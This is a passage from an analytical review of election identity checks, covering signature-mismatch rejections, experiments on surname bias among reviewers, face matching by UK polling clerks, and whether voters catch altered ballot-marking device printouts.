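Washington's audit at first appears to strongly support Dalton's side. The auditors estimated from a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures that 98.7% of county decisions were appropriate. They counted a decision as right if software and the county both accepted the signature. Auditors trained by the State Patrol reviewed the cases in which the two disagreed or the software suspected a forgery. If most of these auditors disagreed with the county, two experienced state reviewers made the final decision.

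However, the 98.7% figure mostly reflects how rarely counties reject signatures. Counties rejected only 0.72%, so even if every rejection had been wrong, they would still have scored over 99% as long as their acceptances were right. The figure is therefore compatible with Street's conclusion. The auditors disagreed with 1.3% of decisions, which is more than all the rejections combined, so many of the disagreements were probably over signatures the counties had accepted.

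The auditors' remark that most rejected signatures were "obviously different" from those on file is harder to reconcile with Street. But the auditors, like the counties, were judging appearance, and a voter's signature can change completely between a driving test at 16 and a ballot at 20. Their agreement with the counties therefore doesn't show whether the voters themselves signed.

The cure process gives better information because the county asks the voter. If she confirms that she signed, the county learns that its reviewers were wrong, but it learns little if she doesn't reply, since she may have moved or ignored the letter. Cures can also lower the share of final rejections that are wrong. In the last column of the table with 0.1% of signatures invalid, reviewers flag about 500 genuine signatures and 34 invalid ones out of 100,000 ballots. If 60% of the genuine voters respond and none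 of the others do, 200 genuine ballots remain, and the share of wrong rejections falls from 94% to 85%.

Street finds signs that election workers learn from such errors and lower their rejection rates over time. He considers their discretion an unexpected protection for eligible voters, but also discusses when it may conflict with democratic norms. This is the closest thing to evidence that feedback changes how election workers judge signatures, and it seems to change their threshold for rejecting one.

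Washington's newer quality checks could have a similar effect. During each election, the state randomly samples signatures that two reviewers have rejected, and a trained person who hasn't seen them before reviews them again. Counties then give their staff feedback on any rejections that this person overturns. Because the sample contains no accepted signatures, reviewers can learn from these checks that they were too strict, but not that they accepted a false signature.

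## Do the reviewer's background and the voter's name change identity checks in elections?

Election workers' own backgrounds might affect how readily they reject a signature, as might the name printed above it, such as Gonzalez or Carlson. There is fairly clear evidence that some kinds of reviewer are stricter with everyone, but the evidence that names matter is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. None of the signature experiments varied training, so they can't show whether it would reduce either effect.

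### Whose ballots Washington rejects

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors*, by Michael Herndon, Kassra Oskooii and Michael Rios, begins with the records of six Washington general elections from 2019 to 2024. The researchers used surnames to classify voters as White or Hispanic. Counties rejected 0.46% of ballots with White surnames and 1.03% of those with Hispanic surnames for a signature mismatch. In the nine most Hispanic counties, all in central Washington, the rates were 0.31% and 0.98%.

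Herndon, Oskooii and Rios conclude that election workers' discretion is the main cause of the signature gap. The Washington State Auditor had attributed such gaps to language or cultural barriers. To test that explanation, the researchers looked at late ballots, which counties reject without judging handwriting. If Hispanic voters simply found voting by mail harder, their ballots should also be late much more often. Statewide, counties rejected 0.37% of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for lateness and 0.30% of those from voters with White surnames, a far smaller gap than for signatures.

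Herndon's doctoral dissertation, *The American Dilemma in Election Administration* (2026), breaks down the central Washington figures by election, which makes the gap in late ballots look much larger.

| General election | Late, White surnames | Late, Hispanic surnames | Hispanic-to-White ratio, late | Hispanic-to-White ratio, signature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.00% | 1.89% | 1.88 | 2.37 |
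| 2020 | 0.06% | 0.15% | 2.57 | 3.49 |
| 2021 | 0.89% | 1.42% | 1.60 | 2.68 |
| 2022 | 0.22% | 0.50% | 2.22 | 2.61 |
| 2023 | 0.60% | 1.10% | 1.83 | 3.07 |
| 2024 | 0.12% | 0.20% | 1.68 | 2.98 |
| All six | 0.38% | 0.50% | 1.33 | 3.13 |

The combined ratio for late ballots, 1.33, is lower than the ratio in any single election because Hispanic voters cast 64% of their ballots in the two presidential elections, compared with 46% for White voters. Voters return fewer late ballots in presidential years than in off-years, as Allard, Grumbach and colleagues found in *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (2026). If Hispanic voters had spread their ballots across the six elections as White voters did, the ratio would have been about 1.8 for late ballots and 2.9 for signatures. The signature gap is still larger, but Hispanic voters in central Washington were also much more likely to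 return their ballots late.

Some of the signature gap could also arise after the review, because the records show only whether a ballot was finally counted. Hispanic voters may be less likely to cure a challenged ballot, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the whole statewide gap. If White voters cured 65% of their challenged ballots, Hispanic voters would have to cure only 22% of theirs.

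### How age could produce the same pattern

Hispanic voters are younger on average than White voters, and counties reject young people's signatures far more often than older people's. In California's 2022 general election, according to Herndon, counties rejected about 3% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 24 for a signature mismatch and 0.13% of those from voters over 65, a 23-fold difference. For late ballots, the rates were 1.26% and 0.14%, a ninefold difference.

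If one group has more young voters than another, the gap between their rejection rates will therefore be larger for signatures than for lateness, even if reviewers never see a name. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another are aged 18 to 24, and everyone else is over 65. At California's rates, counties would reject 0.42% of the first group's ballots and 0.99% of the second's for their signatures, and 0.25% and 0.48% for lateness. Real electorates have people of every age, so we can't use this example to estimate how much of Washington's gap is due to age, but it shows that age can create the pattern that Herndon, Oskooii and Rios attribute to bias.

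In Riverside County, California, about 0.9% of Latino voters and 0.4% of White voters had a ballot rejected for its signature. Among voters under 25, the rates were 3.0% for Latino voters and 3.3% for White voters. Among those over 65, they were 0.2% and 0.1%. In his abstract, Herndon attributes the racial gap largely to age, but in his chapter on California he claims only that age explains at least part of it. He had to estimate voters' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods, and he didn't adjust for voting experience, which young people have less of.

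Young people may have less settled signatures. Reviewers could also react to age, since a first name can suggest roughly when somebody was born, but the reaction would have to be extraordinarily strong to produce a 23-fold difference. Either way, Washington's records can't separate the effect of a Hispanic name from the effect of being young unless they are adjusted for age.

### An experiment with Hispanic and White names

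In autumn 2022, Herndon, Oskooii and Rios asked 1,797 Washington residents to imagine that they were election workers. They judged 24 pairs of signatures online, without software recommendations. Each pair had one signature on paper and one from an electronic pad, with a printed name above them. Nine of the names, such as Maritza Beltran, suggested a Hispanic voter, and 15, such as Owen Hartman, suggested a White one.

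The same volunteer had written both signatures in each of the 24 pairs, so every rejection was a false rejection. The researchers had randomly assigned the names to volunteers of various ethnic backgrounds, which prevented any difference between the handwriting of Hispanic and White people from systematically affecting the results.

Participants accepted 55.0% of the pairs with Hispanic names and 60.5% of those with White names, a gap of 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.3). After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Washington's adult citizens, the gap was 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.6).

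The participants were much stricter than election workers. They had no training, and they weren't told to presume that a signature was valid, as Washington's rules require. They may also have expected a study about signatures to include some forgeries. The 5.5-point gap therefore doesn't apply directly to counties that reject fewer than one signature in 100.

If the gap among participants is real and they needed less evidence to reject a Hispanic-named signature, the same shift in a county reviewer's threshold would raise the rejection rate from 0.46% to about 0.69%, under the usual bell-curve assumption. If two reviewers with the same bias both had to reject the signature, the rate would rise to about 0.78%. The actual rate for Hispanic surnames was 1.03%, so bias would account for roughly 40% to 56% of the gap from 0.46%. That would be a serious injustice, but age and other causes would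 have to explain the rest.

### Nine pairs against fifteen

The gap may not be real, though, because every participant saw a given volunteer's signatures under the same name. The experiment therefore compares nine people's signatures with those of 15 other people. If a volunteer with inconsistent handwriting happened to get the name Maritza Beltran, that would have lowered the average for Hispanic names among all 1,797 participants, and recruiting more participants would not fix this.

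If acceptance rates vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of $s$, chance differences between the two sets have a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{15}} \approx 0.42\,s$$

If we assume a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 6 points, so a gap of 5.5 points could easily arise by chance even if nobody paid attention to the names. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation if the standard deviation is below about 6 points. At 5 points, for example, the standard error is 2 points.

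The published confidence interval is much narrower because it treats the 24 signature pairs as fixed and allows only for variation among participants. A better analysis would treat both the participants and the pairs as samples. The nine tables in the relevant appendix of Herndon's dissertation don't give acceptance rates for each pair, but the researchers have posted replication materials, so others could check how much the rates vary between pairs.

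The Hispanic names are also longer, averaging 14 letters compared with just under 12 for the White names. A volunteer has more chances to write something differently the second time when the name is longer, especially since the name isn't her own. Randomly assigning the volunteers doesn't remove this difference in length, and it's unclear how much the difference affected the results.

Everyone judged the same 24 pairs of signatures, so participants' attitudes provide a separate test. Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards White people and towards immigrants on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the rating for immigrants from the rating for White people and used the difference to predict acceptance, adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics.

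Without survey weights, participants at the most pro-White end of this scale accepted 7.7 points fewer Hispanic-named signatures and 3.7 points fewer White-named signatures than those at the most pro-immigrant end. Only the first result is statistically significant, which Herndon, Oskooii and Rios emphasise. The 4-point difference between the results is the relevant evidence, but separate regressions for the two kinds of name don't test it. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap heavily. Some participants at the pro-White end may have been stricter with everyone.

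### The same signatures under two names

Herndon used a better design in a second experiment, which tested 787 White undergraduates at four universities, again without software. He took four pairs of genuine but illegible signatures from a research database and gave each pair two possible names. For example, a random half of the students saw one pair under the name Jamal Spencer, and the rest saw it under the name James Sullivan. Because both groups saw the same signatures, differences in handwriting couldn't explain a gap between their judgments.

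On average, the students accepted signatures about as often under Black or Latino names as under White names. They accepted the two signatures tested with Black names slightly more often under those names than under White names, and the two tested with Latino names slightly less often, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the first experiment, the odds of acceptance were 0.80 times as high for Hispanic names as for White names. In the second, they were 0.92 times as high, with a 95% range of roughly 0.70 to 1.21. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in the first experiment, so the second result doesn't refute the first.

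The students' attitudes did predict how they reacted to names. Herndon measured ethnocentrism as a student's warmth towards White people minus their average warmth towards Asian, Latino and Black people. For a student who felt equally warm towards all four groups, a minority name raised the odds of acceptance by 11%, which could easily be due to chance. For a student who felt 20 points warmer towards White people, his model implies that the same name lowered the odds by about 18%. He also predicts much larger effects for students with extreme attitudes, but there were few such students.

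The average can therefore be near zero even when reviewers react to the same name in opposite ways. One reviewer might treat a voter called Jamal slightly better than one called James, while another might treat him worse. The result for either voter should not depend on which reviewer checks the envelope.

Herndon told the students that the signatures came from a ballot initiative to expand health care for immigrants, so their feelings about immigrants may have had more influence than they would in an ordinary election. He argues that the experiment should understate the problem because students are probably more racially liberal than election workers. But when he compared the students with respondents to a national survey, their average ethnocentrism was similar to that of White Americans aged 60 or over.

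There is little direct evidence from election offices. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios cite a report that election observers in California seemed to challenge ballots based on surname and party, but acknowledge a lack of evidence that election workers explicitly do the same.

### Which reviewers are stricter with everyone

The larger experiment gives more useful evidence about reviewers' backgrounds. The table below shows differences in acceptance rates, in percentage points, adjusted for the other characteristics listed and for income, ideology and region. The figures come from the appendix to Herndon's dissertation and don't use survey weights.

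| Reviewers compared | Hispanic-named signatures | White-named signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 or over, against under 30 | −9.5 | −14.7 |
| Women, against others | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Postgraduate degree, against high school or less | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Republicans, against Democrats | −5.5 | −4.3 |
| Independents and others, against Democrats | −7.0 | −6.3 |
| White reviewers, against others | −0.8 (not significant) | +1.0 (not significant) |

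Older participants rejected more genuine signatures for both Hispanic and White names. The age difference was larger for White names, so there is no sign that older people were especially strict with Hispanic voters. Women, graduates and Democrats were more lenient with both groups of names.

Some of these differences are larger than the 5.5-point gap between names, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the age figure contrasts the two ends of a wide range. Age and education also weren't randomly assigned, so the table can't show that either caused the difference. The political results also depend on the weights. With the weights applied, Republicans were no stricter than Democrats with Hispanic-named signatures, while conservatives were noticeably stricter than liberals.

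The experiment included no false signatures, so it can't show whether older participants were less skilled or just stricter. Either possibility could matter in practice, since nearly half of American poll workers in 2020 were over 60.

Herndon also cites an experiment by Shino and Smith as evidence that politics affects skill. Participants had to find the two matching signatures in a grid of eight. He reports that Trump supporters were 39.4% likely to find a match and other participants 60.6% likely. The two figures add up to 100%, so they may instead be each group's share of the people who succeeded. In that case, we would also need the number of people in each group to tell which did better.

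### Checking faces at polling stations

Polling clerks face a similar problem when they compare a voter with a photograph. The United Kingdom first required photo identification at a general election in 2024, and temporary clerks had to check it without a machine. Burton, Dimmock and Salton (2026), in *Polling clerks' errors in face matching*, tested 57 people who had done this job and 50 students who hadn't.

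Each participant took two tests, each with 40 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person, so someone who guessed would get about half right. The Glasgow test pairs two good photographs taken on the same day, while the Kent test pairs a studio photograph with a student identity card from months earlier.

| | Polling clerks, average errors | Students, average errors |
|---|---|---|
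| Glasgow Face Matching Test | 16% | 15% |
| Kent Face Matching Test | 36% | 37% |

The clerks had good lighting and as much time as they wanted, yet they were wrong on more than a third of the Kent pairs. Burton and colleagues conclude that clerks can't reliably establish identity from photo ID. Most people easily recognise a familiar face even in a bad picture, which may be why they don't realise how hard it is to match a stranger's face.

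The study reports overall errors, so it doesn't show whether clerks more often accepted the wrong person or rejected the right one. In real elections, nearly all voters are who they claim to be. If clerks behave like the participants in the fingerprint experiment by Growns and colleagues, they will be more likely to let an impostor through because impostors are rare.

Older clerks did worse on both tests, but the relationship was modest. Age explained about 10% of the variation in scores on the Glasgow test and 7% on the Kent test. There was no evidence of a difference between men and women.

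Surprisingly, the students did no better than the clerks, who were 29 years older on average. If scores fell with age in everyone as they did among the clerks, the students should have scored about 5 points higher than the clerks on the Glasgow test and 4 points higher on the Kent test. The lack of an advantage could be chance, or the young people who become polling clerks may be better with faces than the students who volunteered. Either way, an election office would be unwise to expect better checks from replacing its older clerks with students.

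Training doesn't seem to have helped the clerks much. Only 11 of the 57 reported any training in face recognition, and their scores were almost identical to everyone else's. One described being told to look at the nose, eyes and shape of the face. But with so few trained clerks, the study could easily have missed a 5-point improvement. The clerks also weren't randomly assigned to the training.

Burton and colleagues describe better evidence from a study by Towler and colleagues. Nearly 400 people took a face-matching test before and after professional courses of the kind that security agencies use. Most courses had no effect, and the longest produced a very small improvement on some tests. Even so, 93% of attendees thought they had got better. An election office that judges its class by asking staff whether it helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

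This is discouraging for face training, but it may not apply to signatures. Experienced passport officers, police officers and bank tellers match faces about as well as untrained students, but forensic handwriting examiners made far fewer mistakes than laypeople in the experiment by Kam and colleagues. Signatures seem to give a skilled person more usable information than faces do, whether the examiners' advantage comes from training or selection.

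### Personal rules where guidance is thin

Skill doesn't help reviewers who don't know what they are supposed to do with a doubtful case. For *Poll Worker Decision Making at the American Ballot Box*, Suttmann-Lea (2020) interviewed 24 poll workers in Chicago, where staff compare signatures when people vote in person. The poll workers mostly described their own ways of judging a match rather than methods from the manual or their training.

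Poll workers also disagreed about what to do when signatures didn't match, and few of their answers followed the manual's procedure. Some would ask the voter for identification, although Illinois required it only if somebody formally challenged the voter. A poll worker's personal rule could therefore impose an extra requirement on some voters but not others.

Twenty-four interviews can't establish how often this happens, and Suttmann-Lea doesn't claim to identify its causes. The interviews do show why providing a manual doesn't ensure that reviewers follow it. Training could help by making sure staff know the next step, even if it didn't make them better at judging handwriting.

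When poll workers follow personal rules, cues about the voter can also affect whom they check. If the law lets a poll worker decide whom to ask for identification, she may ask people who seem unfamiliar or foreign to her. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios cite several studies, including two by Atkeson and colleagues from 2010 and 2014, that they say suggest poll workers may enforce identification rules in a racially biased way. A rule to ask everyone, or no one, would remove that choice and be easier to enforce than a request to be fair, because a supervisor could see whether staff were following it.

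The Chicago poll workers thought they would be more consistent if they worked in their own neighbourhood and with the same team each time. Knowing the voters would certainly help them check faces, but it wouldn't help voters they don't know, such as newcomers.

### Hiding names, mixing staff and testing skill

If reviewers react to names, the most direct solution is to hide them. *Recommendations for reducing mail ballot rejection rates*, from the behavioural design organisation ideas42, suggests hiding a voter's neighbourhood, race and age during the first review, but it doesn't mention names or report a test of the idea. In Washington, a voter's printed name appears on both the ballot declaration and the reviewers' computer system.

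The best supporting evidence comes from policing, not elections. Herndon describes a study of nearly 100 million American traffic stops, which found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of the drivers police stopped after dark, when race is harder to see. This suggests that hiding a cue can change how officials treat people, but it doesn't show how much election workers react to names.

Hiding the printed name would also work only for some voters, because many signatures are legible enough to reveal the name. The printed name can also be useful, for instance in showing that a husband has signed his wife's envelope, although the reference signatures should usually reveal this too. If most of the gap between Hispanic and White voters comes from age, hiding names will leave most of it in place. An election office could measure the benefits and drawbacks by hiding names on a random half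 of its first reviews.

The available evidence gives less support for more diverse staffing. One survey found that 95% of local election officials were White, and Herndon, Oskooii and Rios argue that such a workforce may share biases. But in their experiment, White participants accepted Hispanic-named signatures only 0.8 points less often than other participants did, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points less often to 2.5 points more often. This suggests that reviewers' race is a poor predictor of how they will judge a signature, though it doesn't rule out a useful effect from diverse staffing. Diverse staff may also help in other ways, such as by speaking to voters in their own language.

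There is a stronger rationale for pairing reviewers with different attitudes. If a signature is rejected only when both reviewers reject it, one reviewer's dislike of a name isn't enough to get it rejected. Bipartisan teams may already provide some of this protection if the two people judge the signature separately before they talk. However, requiring both to reject a signature will also let more false signatures through.

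A skill test selects people by ability, without using age or race as a proxy. Burton and colleagues cite research showing that people differ greatly and consistently in how well they match faces, and that recruiting strong performers improves accuracy. Two of the clerks in their study got every Glasgow pair right, while some scored close to 50% on the tests. Burton and colleagues suggest that election offices could at least turn away the weakest applicants.

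However, a short test would misclassify many clerks, so an office that rejected everyone below a cut-off would turn away some good clerks and keep some poor ones. If a clerk with a true accuracy of 64% took many 40-item tests, luck alone could give her scores a standard deviation of up to 7.6 points. The clerks' Kent scores had a standard deviation of only 8.6 points, so luck may have caused up to about three-quarters of the variance.

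A longer test would be more reliable. For signature reviewers, the office should also score genuine and false signatures separately, so that it doesn't just hire the most lenient applicants.

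## Do prompts and written lists help people catch errors on machine-printed ballots?

Most people don't notice when a voting machine changes one of their choices on the printed ballot, even though they only have to compare the names on the paper with the choices they made a minute earlier. This should be much easier than comparing strangers' signatures or faces, which is hard even with good light and plenty of time. In one experiment, a written list of choices and a spoken question at the right moment raised the share who reported the change from about 7% to 86%, although the second figure comes from only 21 people.

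A ballot-marking device is a touch screen with a printer. The voter chooses on the screen, the machine prints her choices on a paper ballot, and she takes the ballot to a scanner, which counts it. If faulty or hacked software prints the wrong name, only the voter can tell. Officials can later count the paper by hand to check the scanner, but they would count the wrong name too.

### A mock election with altered ballots

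Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling station in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm election, and the machines misprinted one contest on every ballot. An observer noted whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and the researchers recorded who reported the error to a poll worker.

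| What participants got | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| At the scanner, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner, "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
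| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the official-record reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the check-in reminder failed to help people catch errors. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign condition didn't notice the sign, and those who heard the reminder at check-in had nothing to check yet. Spoken prompts at the scanner look more promising, but only eight of the 56 people who heard one without having a list reported the error. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the list with the question produced a significantly higher reporting rate than no prompt.

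With groups this small, one person can change the result by several percentage points. The researchers also seem to have tested the sign and the question without a list on the third day of the study, when fewer people looked at their ballots than in any comparable condition. A different mix of visitors, or an observer who was stricter about what counted as looking, could explain some of the difference.

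The list was the same for everyone and mixed candidates from both parties, so it didn't reflect participants' own preferences. Eight of the 34 people who received it voted differently, some because they refused to vote against their party. One of those eight noticed the error, compared with 19 of the 26 who followed the list. A list can't help much if it doesn't match what the voter chose, but the difference may also arise because people who follow one instruction are more likely to follow the next. Voters who bring their own lists might do better because they care about the choices, or worse because they feel less need to check familiar names.

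### Failing to look and failing to notice

A voter can miss an error by not looking at the printout, or by looking and not noticing it. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured the two separately. They gave 108 people in the Houston area a list of candidates to vote for and let them keep it throughout. They altered every printed ballot. One group read reminders on the screen and heard others before voting and after printing. The rest received none.

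Only 25 of the 108 people in the Houston experiment looked at their printout. The rate was 44% with reminders and 2% without them, so having a list did almost nothing by itself to make people check. The Ann Arbor results couldn't show this, because everyone with a list there also heard a prompt at the scanner. The Houston reminders were given together, so the experiment can't show which one worked. People were also more likely to look at a ballot with five contests (33%) than one with 40 (14%).

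Of the 25 people who looked, 19 (76%) noticed at least one change. Kortum and colleagues conclude that people can detect errors if they check. That is plausible, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 89%, and those who chose to look may have been unusually careful. Some ballots also had 40% of their contests altered, and noticing any one change counted as a success.

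*Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment in which 64 people were told that their job was to find any differences between the printout and their votes. They again had a list, and across 1,440 contests they missed three changes and wrongly marked one correct contest.

The design implies that the researchers altered 224 of those contests, so participants caught almost 99% of the changes and flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the correct contests. That gives a $d'$ above 5, compared with about 2.2 for the laypeople who judged signatures for Kam and colleagues. A training course could teach people very little more about comparing two printed names, but signature reviewers may have a lot to learn about handwriting.

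### A glance is not a check

The Ann Arbor figures don't support the idea that election offices only need to get people to look at their ballots. If we assume that everyone who reported the error had looked at the ballot, we can calculate how many of the people who looked reported it.

| Condition in Ann Arbor | Looked | Reported the error | Share of lookers who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 36 | 6 | 17% |
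| Official-record reminder | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| List plus official-record reminder | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| List plus question | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The official-record reminder more than doubled the share of people who looked at their printed ballots, but those people were no more likely to report the error. Many probably glanced at the printout, saw something that resembled a ballot, and put it in the scanner. The researchers counted two seconds as looking, which isn't long enough to check 13 contests.

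In the 2022 experiment, participants spent an average of 57 seconds checking five contests and 226 seconds checking 40, or about 11 and six seconds per contest respectively. At that pace, a proper check of the Ann Arbor ballot would take roughly 73 to 148 seconds. People who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning, though they may have spent some of that time reporting it, while those who missed it took 43 seconds.

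Voters in real elections can spend even less time checking their ballots. *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review* (Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which DeMillo and Marks watched 87 voters in a primary election with 18 contests. About half reviewed their ballots, for an average of four seconds. *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) also found that voters had no strong habit of verifying printed ballots and that using the machines didn't encourage one.

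With a list, voters also don't have to rely on memory. DeMillo and Marks showed voters who had just left the polls a blank ballot and asked whether it was the one they had voted on. Of the 39 who saw an altered ballot, 22 accepted it, and of the 59 who saw the correct one, eight said it was not the one they had used. That gives a $d'$ of only about 0.9. This task differed from checking a machine-printed ballot because the researchers had changed which contests or candidates appeared, not anyone's selections, and it involved no automated output. Still, the result suggests people remember little of a ballot they have just filled in.

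Earlier experiments with on-screen review pages found the same advantage for people who had instructions on whom to vote for. In Everett's 2007 study, 52% of them noticed a change, compared with 12% of those who made their own choices. Campbell and Byrne found a smaller difference in 2009, 64% compared with 44%. They also found that 69% of people noticed when a vote disappeared, but only 39% noticed when one candidate's name replaced another's. To notice a wrong name, people have to remember the right one or have it written down, which they don't need to do to notice a blank.

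A prompt therefore gets voters to start checking, and a list gives them something to check against. The wording of the prompt may matter too. When voters had a list, asking about "each selection" worked much better than mentioning the official record, though the groups had only 21 and 13 people. An election office could combine prompts and lists by encouraging voters to fill in a sample ballot at home and having a poll worker ask the "each selection" question before they reach the scanner. Voters would need a private place to check and a way to destroy their lists so that nobody else could read them.

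### How many voters have to notice?

A voter who catches an error protects her own vote, but exposing a machine that is changing votes requires enough complaints to make officials investigate. Bernhard and colleagues calculate how many complaints an attack would produce.

Suppose the reported winner leads by a share $m$ of all ballots. Switching one vote changes the margin by two, so an attacker must successfully alter at least $m/2$ of the ballots to have changed the result. If voters detect and correct a share $d$ of the misprints, the attacker has to misprint more ballots to make up for the corrections, a total of $m/[2(1-d)]$. The share of all voters who complain is then at least

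$$a = \frac{m\,d}{2(1-d)}$$

With a margin of 0.5%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain if the detection rate were 6.6%, compared with about one in 67 if it were 86%. A polling place with 1,000 voters would probably get no complaints at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher one.

Modest improvements in detection don't help much. Doubling the detection rate from 7% to 14% still produces only about one complaint per 2,500 voters. If officials investigated when one voter in 1,000 complained, voters would need to catch about 29% of misprints. If officials would rerun an election only after one voter in 100 complained, voters would need to catch 80%.

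Detecting an attack would be far easier if fewer voters used the machines. In Maryland, where 1.8% of voters used ballot-marking devices, an attacker would have to misprint a large share of those ballots. A detection rate of 6.7% would then lead 1% of the machines' users to complain. These calculations assume the attacker picks voters at random. Software could instead target voters who seem less likely to check, such as those who leave contests blank.

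Officials also have to recognise that a complaint may be a sign of a problem with the machine. Wallach notes in *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) that a voter who finds an error will probably assume she made it and ask for a fresh ballot. Every election has some of these requests, so they point to a problem only if there are clearly more than usual. In the Ann Arbor exit survey, five of the 44 people who described a discrepancy thought it might have been their own mistake. When a poll worker asked another participant whether they had reviewed the printout, the participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

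### Who notices

Bernhard and colleagues found no correlation between noticing the error and age, education, ethnicity or gender. This is weak evidence that education makes no difference, because about 85% of participants had at least a four-year degree and only five had never been to college. The sample was also 80% white. So few people noticed the error in most conditions that the study could have missed even a fairly large gap between groups.

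Voting experience looked more important. Of the participants who said they had voted in the 2018 midterm, 20% noticed the error, compared with one of the 32 who hadn't. The ballot came from that election, so the contests would have been more familiar to those who voted in it. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and regular voters may differ from non-voters in many other ways.

The 2020 Houston study had a more varied sample, about half of it African American, but Kortum and colleagues don't report detection rates for different groups. In the 2022 study, almost every reviewer caught every error, so detection could hardly vary with background. This suggests that background has little effect when the task is clear and reviewers have the right answer in front of them, though it may still matter in other conditions.

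In her experiments on review screens, Everett examined whether demographics and personality were linked to noticing changes. According to Quesenbery and colleagues, openness to experience was the only personality trait that predicted this. Following news about election security also predicted careful checking. Both may reflect a willingness to consider that the machine could be wrong, which an election office can encourage in everyone.

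### When the mark itself is unclear

Reviewers' politics do matter when they have to interpret a ballot rather than compare it with a known answer. In Alaska's recount of a 2024 measure to repeal ranked choice voting, some voters had marked ballots with a tick or an X instead of filling in an oval. The state's elections director ruled on such ballots while observers watched (Alaska Public Media, *Can you guess how these 10 ambiguous Ballot Measure 2 votes were counted?*, 2024). Anyone who counts paper ballots by hand may face similar decisions.

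Ubel and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Partisan vision biases determination of voter intent*, showed four ambiguous ballots to 899 adults in Minnesota while the state's US Senate election was still in dispute. They randomly varied the names on the ballots between three groups. On all four ballots, participants' own voting preferences strongly biased their judgments of what the voter had meant. Participants judged the ballots themselves and had no machine output to check.

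The bias depends on both the reviewer's background and a cue on the ballot. A Democrat has no reason to read a stray mark generously until she sees which candidate's name is next to it. These biases can cancel out in the average, like the students' opposite reactions to voters' names in Herndon's second experiment. A bipartisan team may balance the two sides, but its members may also disagree on every difficult ballot.

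More specific instructions are another remedy. Kopko, Bryner and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder?*, 2011) simulated a hand recount after a disputed election and gave counters either ambiguous or specific instructions for determining a voter's intent. The counters' party identification affected their decisions more under the ambiguous instructions. A counter who is told only to judge what the voter intended can find a reason for the answer she prefers, but a rule that an X beside a name is a vote for that candidate gives her less freedom to do so.

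Kopko and colleagues examined instructions and reviewer background in the same experiment, so their results are unusually direct evidence that instructions can reduce an effect of background. But the results don't show that the counts became more accurate. Counters following a specific rule could still misread an X that a voter put beside a name to reject it, and because ballots are secret, officials can't ask the voter what she meant. Researchers could test accuracy by having people mark ballots with known intentions, then giving those ballots to counters who follow different rules.

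State laws vary in how much guidance they give. In *"X" Marks the Spot, Or Does It?*, Kopko (2021) classified how specific the rules are in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, using the legal text and pictures of disputed ballots. Pictures seem particularly useful as a job aid because a strange mark is easier to compare with an example than with a written description, though they won't cover every mark voters make.

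### Getting poll workers to do it at the right moment

Spoken prompts depend on poll workers, who have many other tasks and usually do the job only once or twice a year. Reminders at check-in and at the scanner take about the same time to say, so a manual should specify when to say them as well as what to say.

The Center for Civic Design's *Effective poll worker materials* (2018) sets out ten rules for writing poll worker manuals. The Center, a non-profit that works on election design, took most of them from research by Dana Chisnell and Susan Becker for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rules include addressing only poll workers, numbering the steps in the order people perform them, and putting a warning before the action it concerns. One "before" example explains that two plugs are colour-coded so that poll workers can match them to the power supply. The "after"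 version tells them to insert the plug with the red dot into the outlet with the red dot.

This is sensible advice, but the Center reports no experiment comparing error rates with and without it. The Center says the rules come from research and practice, including work with election officials, which supports them as good writing advice but doesn't show how many mistakes they prevent. The rules mostly concern operating equipment, so they should help poll workers remember a step more than they help anyone judge a doubtful signature. A county that followed the last rule, to watch poll workers follow the instructions without helping them, would at least learn where its own manual fails.

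Many counties could benefit from that kind of test. *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (Gomen, Karusala and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 US election officials and survey responses from 45, with some people doing both. About 73% of those surveyed had seen preventable mistakes with election technology, and 44% weren't confident that poll workers could troubleshoot it. Officials chose to take part, so these percentages may not represent the country, but they do reflect working conditions in a range of places.

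Election officials make much of the reference material themselves. In the survey, 68% felt they had to make their own training materials, and about 77% had made or used documentation by other election officials. Two-thirds agreed that what they need to know is often not written down. One official explained that the vendor's manual covers how to turn a machine on, but not when to do it or which security checks to run. Another described poll workers panicking when the instructions didn't match what they saw, a mismatch that can easily happen when the screen for closing the polls changes every year.

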